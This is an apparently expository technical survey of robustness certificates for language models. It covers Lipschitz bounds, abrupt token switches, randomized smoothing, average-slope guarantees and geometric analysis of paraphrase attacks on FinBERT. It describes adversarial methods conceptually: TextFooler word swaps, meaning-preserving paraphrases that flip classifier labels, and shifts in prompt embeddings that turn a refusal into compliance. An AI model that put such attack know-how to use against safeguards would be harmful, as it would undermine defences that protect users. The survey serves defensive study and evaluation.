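A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and these scores change continuously with the prompt's vectors, but the answer that a user reads can change abruptly. If the model always picks the most likely token, a tiny shift in the vectors can switch the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure". That word then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the two answers may have nothing in common.

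Any score that depends on the finished answer, such as a judge's rating of how harmful it is, can therefore jump. Like the score on decoded texts, it then has no finite Lipschitz constant on a region that contains the jump. A smoother attention layer wouldn't help, because the jump comes from choosing a token.

Classifiers avoid this problem because a certificate can use the scores they compute before choosing a label. Token scores can also be used to certify an exact answer. As long as the answer so far is unchanged, only the prompt's vectors differ at the next step, so each token has its own certified radius. The whole answer stays the same within the smallest of these radii. Suppose each score in a 200-token answer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and the smallest margin is 0.002, where the model nearly ties between "big" and "large". The whole answer is then certified only within a radius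 of 0.0005, even though either word would do.

Sampling removes the abrupt switch, but small differences accumulate. Suppose a shift in the vectors changes the model's next-token distribution by at most one percentage point at each step. Two runs matched as closely as possible then have at most a 1% chance of diverging at each token. The probability of a harmful answer could therefore differ between the two prompts by up to 40 percentage points after 50 tokens and 87 after 200.

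### Uneven spacing between tokens

Researchers often assume that data lie on or near a manifold, a space that looks flat close up and has the same dimension everywhere, like the surface of a ball. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the token embeddings of four open language models.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension k, the count should grow in proportion to r to the power k for small r, so plotting its logarithm against log r should give a straight line with slope k. A sudden change of slope is evidence against a manifold that curves only gently. The test rejected the hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 of Pythia's 50,254, 40 of Mistral's 32,016, and 33 of Llemma's 32,016.

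The smallest p-values were below one in a million after correcting for the number of tests, so some irregularities are probably real. The number of rejections is harder to interpret because, if the 0.001 threshold applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 for GPT-2 and 32 for Llemma.

The estimated dimension varies widely across GPT-2's tokens. At small distances, it was 20 or less for a quarter of them and 531 or more for another quarter. Increasing a radius by 1% adds about a fifth more tokens where the dimension is 20, but would multiply the number of tokens by almost 200 where it is 531. Two prompts with the same certified radius can therefore have very different levels of protection.

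Robinson and colleagues conclude that prompts containing irregular tokens will probably get less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work. They prove that, under certain conditions, the irregular shape persists into the model's output. The theorem doesn't limit or measure how fast the output changes.

The irregularities do limited damage to certificates. A ball of vectors is part of the full vector space, which is a manifold however the tokens are arranged, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. The proof for a ball needs no assumption about where the tokens lie inside it. The irregularities do undermine methods that assume a smooth surface through the tokens and move along it or use it to measure distance in meaning.

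### Smoothness by assumption

Some recent papers begin by mapping prompts or answers to vectors and then assume that the quantity of interest changes smoothly there.

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) map each prompt to two coordinates, scored from 0 to 1 for how indirect the request is and how much authority the user claims. They also use a sentence encoder. Other models score how harmful each response is, also from 0 to 1. The paper states explicitly that its Lipschitz constants refer to distances after this mapping, not to edits of the prompt.

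A single point on this map may have more than one harm score, as with an outside encoder, because two requests can be equally indirect and claim equal authority while asking for different things. The search also divides the map into 625 cells and keeps only the most harmful result found in each, so it shows only how these maxima vary. Even the maxima change abruptly at some levels of authority. For GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues report that small changes can flip the result between high and low harm.

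They nevertheless assume a Lipschitz constant L to argue that no smooth rewriting of prompts can remove every harmful region while leaving safe prompts unchanged. If the rewriting has Lipschitz constant K, their lower bound on the harm score after rewriting is 0.5 − L·K·d, where d is the distance to the nearest safe prompt. They estimated L at 6.75 for Llama-3-8B and found no violations of this bound with three defences.

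This test could hardly have failed. The lowest estimate of K was 13.14, which makes L·K about 89, so the formula's lower limit on the harm score drops below zero once d exceeds 0.006. Harm scores cannot be negative, so only prompts extremely close to a safe one could have contradicted the formula. The formula also assumes a safe region whose edge has a score of exactly 0.5, but actual prompts are separate points, and the nearest safe one may score 0.1.

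*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes two smoothness assumptions to analyse false statements by language models. One is that the encoder applied to answers is Lipschitz with respect to edit distance. Any encoder whose vectors have length 1 satisfies this with a constant of at most 2, because no two such vectors are more than 2 apart and different texts are at least one edit apart. But a constant of 2 allows a single edit to reverse the vector.

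Zeng and colleagues also make a stronger assumption, that the average vector of the model's answers changes smoothly, with a bounded second derivative, when the model's internal state is disturbed. Averaging over sampled answers makes this plausible. But if the model always picks the most likely token, the average is the vector of a single answer and can change abruptly. Their bound also contains a term that grows exponentially with the answer's length. Computing the slopes in the bound is impractical for a large model, so they replace them with a simpler score for detecting errors. That score can be useful if it performs well in tests, but it does not provide a formal guarantee.

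Measuring slopes instead of assuming them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher compares thousands of pairs of prompts and finds that the score typically changes by 0.04 per unit of distance, and by less than 1.5 per unit for 95% of pairs. With a margin of 0.6, the typical slope would give a radius of 7.5, and the 95th percentile a radius of 0.2. But if a single untested pair has a slope of 30, no constant below 30 is valid and the certified radius is at most 0.01.

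The steepest slope in a sample of prompt pairs gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because an unsampled pair may be steeper, and a certificate requires an upper bound. A line fitted to the sample is even less informative than the steepest slope, since it averages sharp changes with the many pairs whose outputs barely differ.

### Continuity in long prompts

One proof of smoothness does concern prompts. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* measures the distance between two prompts as the share of tokens that differ. Under this distance, continuity is trivial for prompts of any one length, but the paper's theorem is stronger because a single threshold works for every length.

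One continuity theorem covers transformers with bounded positional encodings, such as rotary encoding, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. For any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's probabilities for any next token differ by at most ε. If δ were 0.01, one could change up to ten tokens in a prompt of 1,000, or a hundred in a prompt of 10,000. The proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for attention.

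The reason is that attention takes averages. If the vectors are bounded, so are the scores that determine the weights, and a small enough share of the tokens cannot dominate the average. That share may have to be very small, however. If the scores can range from −5 to 5, one token in a thousand can still receive 96% of the weight, while one in a million can receive at most about 2%.

The theorem proves that δ exists but does not give its value for any model. If δ is 0.001, a prompt of fewer than 1,000 tokens has no neighbours within that distance, so the guarantee covers only the prompt itself.

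Where the guarantee does apply, it limits how sharply the model can respond to small changes that matter. Replacing one word with "not" in a 2,000-token contract changes 0.05% of the tokens, and it may reverse the right answer. If δ is at least that large, a model that gives an answer high probability for one version must give it nearly the same probability for the other. The same paper proves that no transformer of this kind can learn to continue every repeating sequence with a fixed degree of certainty. For example, a sequence of zeros with a single 1 every thousand symbols is too close to a sequence of only zeros.

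The same insensitivity appeared in experiments on practical tasks. In one, models received 100 pairs of Python functions and had to say whether the code would compile. The functions in each pair differed in one token, which introduced a syntax error in one version. Llama-3-8B changed its answer for 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 for none. Larger models in one family did better than smaller ones. The tested models were small and had to answer immediately. The theorem doesn't cover models that write out more reasoning as prompts get longer.

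An older failure may have a similar explanation. Language models often completed "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with the same word, "dog". In *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) had suggested that attention might be too smooth to register the negation. They proved that attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs under a distance that measures how far, on average, one prompt's token vectors would have to move to match another's, even if the prompts differ in length.

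Vuckovic and colleagues' bound is too large to support their explanation by itself. When the inputs are single numbers between −10 and 10 and the learned weights are 1, the bound is about 10⁹⁰, which allows practically any change in the output. They present the explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring how far the vectors for negated sentences move.

### Smoothing a model that isn't smooth

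The strongest remedy is randomized smoothing, which doesn't require finding the model's Lipschitz constant. As the first section explained, smoothing gives the rescaled vote, Φ⁻¹(p), a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however abruptly the model's output changes. This holds for any measurable function f of the prompt's vectors with values from 0 to 1, such as one that equals 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies. Any function that a program can compute is measurable.

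Suppose f is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, so an arbitrarily small step across zero changes f from 0 to 1. After smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, p(z) is the probability that z plus the noise is at least zero, which is Φ(z/σ). Rescaling by Φ⁻¹ gives z/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ. Smoothing therefore removes the jump, and the general bound of 1/σ cannot be lowered because this example reaches it.

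For a 32-layer model, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave a certified radius of 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Randomized smoothing adds noise only once, at the input, so its radius doesn't depend on the number of layers. With σ = 0.5, that radius is 0.64 if 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer.

Smoothing repairs the slope and the jump, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed model, and its radius is still a distance between embedding vectors. Extending the guarantee to other prompts requires a displacement bound, which limits how far a change to the prompt can move its embedding.

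Free text is also hard to certify by majority vote, because a thousand noisy copies of a request may produce a thousand different answers. A judge can sort the answers into classes such as "refuses" and "complies", and the certificate then covers the majority class. This is enough to guarantee a refusal, but it is much less useful for a medical question, where two answers can both count as "complies" and recommend different doses. Because the judge is part of the function f, the certificate covers the judge's verdict even where it is wrong.

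Voting on one token at a time would certify the text itself. RESTA votes this way on the first 20 tokens, without a certificate. With 10,000 noisy copies for each token, an answer of 200 tokens would take two million runs of the model. The chance of error would also add up, so a limit of 0.1% per token allows up to 20% for the whole answer. Keeping the total at 0.1% would require a limit of 0.0005% per token. The certified radius would again be that of the closest vote in the answer, even if that vote was between synonyms such as "big" and "large".

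## Guarantees that hold on average or near one text

Randomized smoothing provides a worst-case guarantee by changing the model. A developer who wants to leave the model unchanged can accept a weaker guarantee that bounds the slope either on average over ordinary texts or only near one text. Neither approach requires the model to have a finite Lipschitz constant, so both can apply to transformers.

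### An average slope

Sun and colleagues regard language as non-metrizable, so they measure the distance between two texts by comparing the vectors that the texts produce in a chosen hidden layer of the model. They use the model's loss, which measures how wrong an answer is, in place of its output.

The volatility of a text x is the average, over other texts x′, of

|loss(x) − loss(x′)| / d(x, x′),

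where d is the distance between the hidden vectors and the texts x′ come at random from the data. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at that layer if its average volatility over all texts is below ε. A Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest ratio, while ε covers only the average one.

Suppose a film review has a loss of 0.1, and the data contain three other reviews. Two of them lie at distances 2 and 4 with losses of 0.3 and 0.5, so the ratio of the difference in loss to the distance is 0.1 for each. The third lies at distance 0.5 with a loss of 1.1, which gives a ratio of 2. The volatility is the average of the three ratios, about 0.73, and nearly all of it comes from the close neighbour that the model gets wrong.

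Using the loss helps with pairs such as "I am happy" and "I am sad", which a sentiment classifier should label differently even if their vectors are close. A classifier that labels both correctly has a low loss on both, so the pair adds little to its volatility. However, a model that is equally wrong about every text has a volatility of zero.

### What the average proves

The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and its average is at most ε, it reaches a value v with probability at most ε/v.

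Draw two texts at random. If they are closer than δ and their losses differ by more than η, the ratio of loss change to distance is above η/δ. Since the ratio averages less than ε, Markov's inequality gives

P(closer than δ, and losses differ by more than η) ≤ εδ/η.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, at most 5% of random pairs are both that close and that different in loss.

Sun and colleagues state a stronger theorem. They choose a reference set of texts and consider only texts whose hidden vectors lie within δ of it. They conclude that, in the limit of a very small reference set and an unbounded hidden space, the loss changes by more than η for at most a fraction εδ/η of those nearby texts.

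That conclusion doesn't follow, because random texts are rarely close to each other. Suppose only one pair in 1,000 is closer than 0.5. Even if every one of those pairs differed in loss by more than 1, they would make up only 0.1% of all pairs, well under the 5% limit. Bounding the probability for close pairs alone requires dividing 0.05 by the probability that a pair is close. Here that gives 0.05/0.001 = 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

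The published proof divides by a lower bound on that probability, but the bound is valid only when δ is very large. For a reference set that contains 1% of the data, δ would have to exceed 1.6 times the largest distance between any two texts. The limit εδ/η comes from using the bound outside its valid range, where it implies that a random text almost certainly lies close to a set with almost no probability.

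The paper's program for certifying a trained model uses the same formula, so its results are not valid certificates. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that the results may not be informative for text unless one can map hidden vectors back to inputs.

A developer could repair the bound by measuring what fraction of random pairs are close. If 20% of pairs were closer than δ, the 5% in the example would imply a limit of 25% among those pairs. But a neighbourhood that contains a fifth of the data would include many unrelated texts.

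### An attacker who looks for rare prompts

Even the repaired bound describes randomly drawn texts, not prompts chosen by an attacker. Suppose an attacker finds two prompts whose hidden vectors are 0.01 apart and whose losses differ by 10. Any Lipschitz constant that covers this pair must be at least 1,000. But if the pair turns up once in a billion random draws, it adds only a millionth to the average volatility. A model with an ε of 0.1 could have a hundred thousand such pairs.

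The weighting does solve one problem with embedding certificates, because vectors that correspond to no text have zero probability and the model's behaviour on them cannot affect the result. But the near-random strings that automated attacks find are also very improbable in ordinary data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect against such attacks on large language models.

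A text can also have low volatility just because it is far from everything else in the data. The large distances make the ratios small, and their average doesn't measure how the model treats a slightly altered version of the text. An unusual harmful request could easily be this isolated.

Isolation is also why Sun and colleagues can prove that knowledge continuity need not reduce accuracy. Their proof uses the discrete metric, under which no two texts are close, so any model with small enough losses is knowledge continuous. They call such metrics degenerate. Another of their theorems avoids degenerate metrics, but it assumes a continuous function and thinly spread data.

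### Does lower volatility make models harder to attack?

The experiments don't depend on the faulty bound. Sun and colleagues trained seven language models to classify IMDB film reviews, then attacked them with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for similar ones until the model's answer changes. The models' volatility, averaged over layers, explained 35% of the variance in the attack's success. With seven models, two unrelated quantities would correlate at least this strongly about one time in six. Adding the models' size and type raised this to 48%, but that regression fits five variables to seven models.

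They also trained models with a penalty on volatility. At each training step, the program picks a hidden layer at random, estimates its volatility from the current batch of texts, and adds a small multiple of the estimate to the loss. The table gives accuracy on IMDB reviews attacked by TextFooler.

| Model | Ordinary training | Training on TextFooler's own examples | Training with the volatility penalty |
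|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.9% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 63.9% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| T5 | 53.9% | 77.8% | 89.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose by about one percentage point in each case. Training with the penalty was also up to twice as fast as with the method that uses TextFooler's examples, because the penalty doesn't require running an attack. On ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool language models, most gains were below five points and one of the nine scores fell.

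The gains on IMDB may be overstated. The attack could query the model only 300 times per review, and an attacker allowed more queries might do better. The models with the penalty also trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the ordinary ones.

Robustness improved as soon as the penalty had any weight, and further tenfold increases added little. If lower volatility were the only cause of this improvement, one might expect a heavier penalty to help more. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining successful attacks may have changed the right answer, in which case no training could prevent them.

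The choice of layer made more difference. When the program mostly picked layers near the input, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.2%, and its ordinary accuracy dropped to 87.0%. Distances in early layers probably reflect wording more than meaning, so smoothness there is less useful.

Volatility, like a radius around token embeddings, depends on the scale of the vectors, so training can lower the penalty partly by spreading them apart. This spreading doesn't change the product εδ in the bound, because δ for the same texts grows by the same factor that ε shrinks.

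### Two encoders and one text

An average over the data cannot certify a particular prompt. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) instead looks for the worst small change to a single text.

The attack that prompted their work targets financial sentiment classifiers. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to paraphrase financial sentences, which changed many of the labels assigned by two leading classifiers, FinBERT and FinGPT. tommijohnsen's review of the 2026 journal version, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reports that FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% on paraphrases of its own training data. For example, replacing "narrowed" with "fell" in a sentence about a company's net loss could switch FinBERT's label from positive to negative.

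Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use two encoders because the attack looks for paraphrases that are close to the original under one model but far from it under the classifier. A judging encoder is used to test whether a text has kept its meaning, and the attacker may use any text whose judging vector lies within a distance r of the original's. The classifier's own encoder produces the vector from which the classifier's last layer computes a label.

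This defines a perturbation set whose membership is easy to check, since anyone can run the judging encoder on a new text and see whether it is within the budget r. It is harder to bound the classifier's behavior on all the texts in the set.

The model assumes that small changes to the text come in q directions, with a list of numbers u giving the amount of change in each. If the changes are tiny, both encoders' vectors move in proportion to u. The squared distances they move are then

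uᵀAu for the classifier's encoder, and uᵀBu for the judging encoder,

where A and B are square tables of numbers computed from each encoder's slopes. The attackability index is the largest ratio of the two:

λ* = max uᵀAu / uᵀBu.

Within a judging distance r, the classifier's vector can therefore move by at most r√λ*.

Suppose there are two directions, with A = diag(9, 1) and B = diag(0.25, 1), meaning tables with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One unit of change in direction 1 moves the classifier's vector by 3 and the judging vector by 0.5, a ratio of 6. In direction 2, both move by 1. No mixture of the two directions does better than 6, because

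9u₁² + u₂² ≤ 36 × (0.25u₁² + u₂²).

So λ* is 36, and a budget of r lets an attacker move the classifier's vector by up to 6r.

The square root of λ* is a Lipschitz constant for the classifier's vector relative to the judging distance, but only for tiny changes to this text. This gives a certificate much like the one for images. If the classifier's vector is a distance γ from the boundary where the label changes, then in the linear model the label stays the same for budgets up to γ/√λ*, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.3.

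This radius can be much too small, because only movement towards the boundary changes the label. If the boundary in the example lies along direction 2, the vector approaches it by only r, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.3. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore also compute an adjusted margin, γ/s, where s is the largest movement towards the boundary per unit of budget.

Real encoders aren't linear, so a certificate also has to allow for curvature. Curvature adds at most Cr²/(2β) to the movement, where C bounds how fast the slopes of the classifier's encoder change and β is the smallest eigenvalue of B, here 0.25. If C were 10, the certified budget in the example would shrink from 0.05 to about 0.044, before allowing for a similar error in the judging encoder. But this bound has to hold throughout the region, and finding a useful one for a transformer is hard in much the same way as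 finding a Lipschitz constant. The experiments measure the curvature error instead of bounding it.

### Directions the judging encoder misses

Suppose the judging encoder in the example doesn't respond to direction 1, so B = diag(0, 1). An attacker can then move as far in that direction as the linear model allows without using any of the budget, while the classifier's vector moves by 3 per unit. The ratio divides 9 by zero, so no finite index exists, and reducing r doesn't help. The index is finite only if the judging encoder responds to every direction that the classifier's encoder responds to.

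This can happen with ordinary software, for instance when the judging encoder cuts off a long text that the classifier reads in full.

One remedy is to add a small number ν to each diagonal entry of B, so that a change in any direction has a nonzero size. In the example, ν = 0.01 makes the index 900 and ν = 0.0001 makes it 90,000, so the result depends mainly on the choice of ν. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used this remedy in their experiments and found their results stable over a hundredfold range of ν. They note that the adjusted index, unlike the original, also depends on the choice of coordinates for u.

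A high index is also ambiguous, because it is calculated on the assumption that the judging encoder is right. The classifier may be reacting to wording that has no effect on meaning, which is a real weakness, or it may be responding correctly to a change of meaning that the encoder fails to capture. Sentence encoders often place a negated sentence closer to the original than they place a paraphrase, so a sentiment classifier that handles "not" properly could have a high index for that reason alone.

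### Tests on financial sentences

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the model on FinBERT, with a small sentence encoder as the judge. They used 190 financial sentences whose sentiment all annotators had agreed on and FinBERT had labelled correctly.

Their experiments used two kinds of direction. For the first, they replaced each token with a mixture of tokens and varied the mixtures in 32 random directions. This variation is smooth but produces no actual texts. For the second, they generated up to 40 paraphrases per sentence with Leippold and Turetken's attack and treated the shift to each paraphrase as a direction. This left 185 usable sentences.

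In the paraphrase test, the adjusted margin ranked sentences well by how easily they flipped. In 91% of pairs, a sentence that flipped within a typical budget had a smaller adjusted margin than one that did not (an AUC of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5). Among sentences that flipped, the rank correlation between the adjusted margin and the smallest budget that produced a flip was 0.58.

However, the prediction is partly circular. Computing the adjusted margin in this test requires running every paraphrase through FinBERT's encoder, and FinBERT's last layer could then label each paraphrase with little extra computation. If a paraphrase crosses the boundary used in the calculation, the linear model already includes it, so the adjusted margin can hardly be larger than that paraphrase's distance. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can find fragile sentences before anyone has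 tried the paraphrases. The token mixtures could provide such a prediction, but the AUC and the correlation don't come from them.

The linear model also greatly overestimated how many sentences could flip, predicting 97% when a search through all the paraphrases found flips for 39%.

Part of the gap arises because the linear model combines paraphrases in ways that no text does. Suppose a sentence is 0.6 from the boundary. Two paraphrases move it 0.5 and 0.2 towards the boundary, so neither changes the label. Each has a judging vector about 0.3 from the original's, but the two judging vectors are only 0.04 apart. The linear model allows a move from the original along the difference between the paraphrases, which gets 0.3 closer to the boundary over a distance of 0.04. Moving twice as far reaches the boundary at a budget of 0.08, although there may be no text at that point.

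The rest of the gap comes from the limited search, since other paraphrases might have flipped more sentences. The reported numbers are also not quite consistent, because the correlation of 0.58 covers 184 flipped sentences, while 39% of 185 is about 72. The paper does not explain the difference. The 39% figure is closer to the result reported by tommijohnsen, where the original attack changed FinBERT's prediction for 30% of sentences in the same collection.

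The guarantees were much weaker than the rankings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive an upper bound on the share of sentences that can flip within a given budget. The version based on λ* reached 100% almost immediately, and the one based on movement towards the boundary reached it at a budget of about 0.2. No paraphrase lay within a budget of about 0.25, so at every budget large enough to include a paraphrase, the bounds allowed every sentence to flip.

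The λ* version is looser because FinBERT's boundary doesn't lie in the direction where its vectors move most. For a typical sentence, λ* was about 110 times the corresponding squared movement towards the boundary with token mixtures, and about 30 times with paraphrases. A certificate based on λ* would therefore certify a smaller budget than one based on the adjusted margin, by a factor of roughly ten for token mixtures and five for paraphrases.

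The linear approximation was accurate over a similarly short range. With token mixtures, it closely matched the movement of FinBERT's vector up to a budget of about 0.03, far below the distance to the nearest paraphrase. Beyond that budget, the vector moved less than the approximation predicted. The approximation may well be accurate close to a sentence, but the attacker's texts are farther away.

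### When a failed search counts as evidence

A single paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the classifier's label proves that the classifier isn't robust. If a search finds no such paraphrase, it rules out only the texts it tried. Similarly, finding no failures among samples around a latent vector reveals little about the worst vector nearby.

The FinBERT experiment shows how much a failed search can miss. The search found flips for about 11% of the sentences with four paraphrases per sentence, 31% with up to 25, and 39% with all of them. A tester who stopped at four would have missed more than two thirds of the sentences known to be fragile.

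A failed search does count as evidence if the candidates are spread densely enough. Suppose every point within a judging distance r − c of the original has a candidate within c of it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove the following for the linear model, with s again the largest movement towards the boundary per unit of budget:

1. The worst point at distance r − c moves the classifier's vector (r − c)s towards the boundary.
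2. Some candidate is within c of that point. By the triangle inequality it is within r of the original, so the attacker may use it.
3. The remaining gap of at most c changes the movement by at most cs.
4. The best candidate therefore moves the vector at least (r − 2c)s towards the boundary.

If no candidate reaches the boundary, then (r − 2c)s is less than γ, so nothing within a budget of r − 2c can reach it either. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.05, a search that finds no such candidate certifies the text up to a budget of 0.4.

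The number of candidates required grows exponentially with the number of directions, q. Covering a ball of radius 0.45 with balls of radius 0.05 takes at least 9^q of them, because their total volume must be at least that of the larger ball. The minimum is therefore 81 candidates for two directions, about 3.5 billion for ten, and about 3 × 10³⁰ for the 32 directions in the token experiment. In the paraphrase experiment, each new paraphrase also added a direction, which multiplied the minimum by nine.

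Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that enough randomly sampled candidates will probably cover the ball, but the number needed still grows exponentially. Their theorem also assumes that the sampler can reach every part of the ball with some minimum density, and they point out that a program that generates separate texts does not meet this condition.

The covering condition may be impossible to meet with texts, since parts of the ball may contain none. An empty region is harmless because an attacker can't use it. But a tester who finds no text in a region usually can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it.

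For one fixed classifier, the search could in principle be much smaller, because the linear model gives the direction that moves the vector fastest towards the boundary. With a budget of 0.5, five candidates spaced 0.1 apart along that line come within 0.05 of every point on it. The best of them produces at least 90% of the worst-case movement, however many other directions there are. The tester would still need texts that lie on the line. In the FinBERT experiment, the largest gap between paraphrases in that direction typically spanned 83% of the budget. A classifier with a different last layer would need a new search, because its worst direction would be different.
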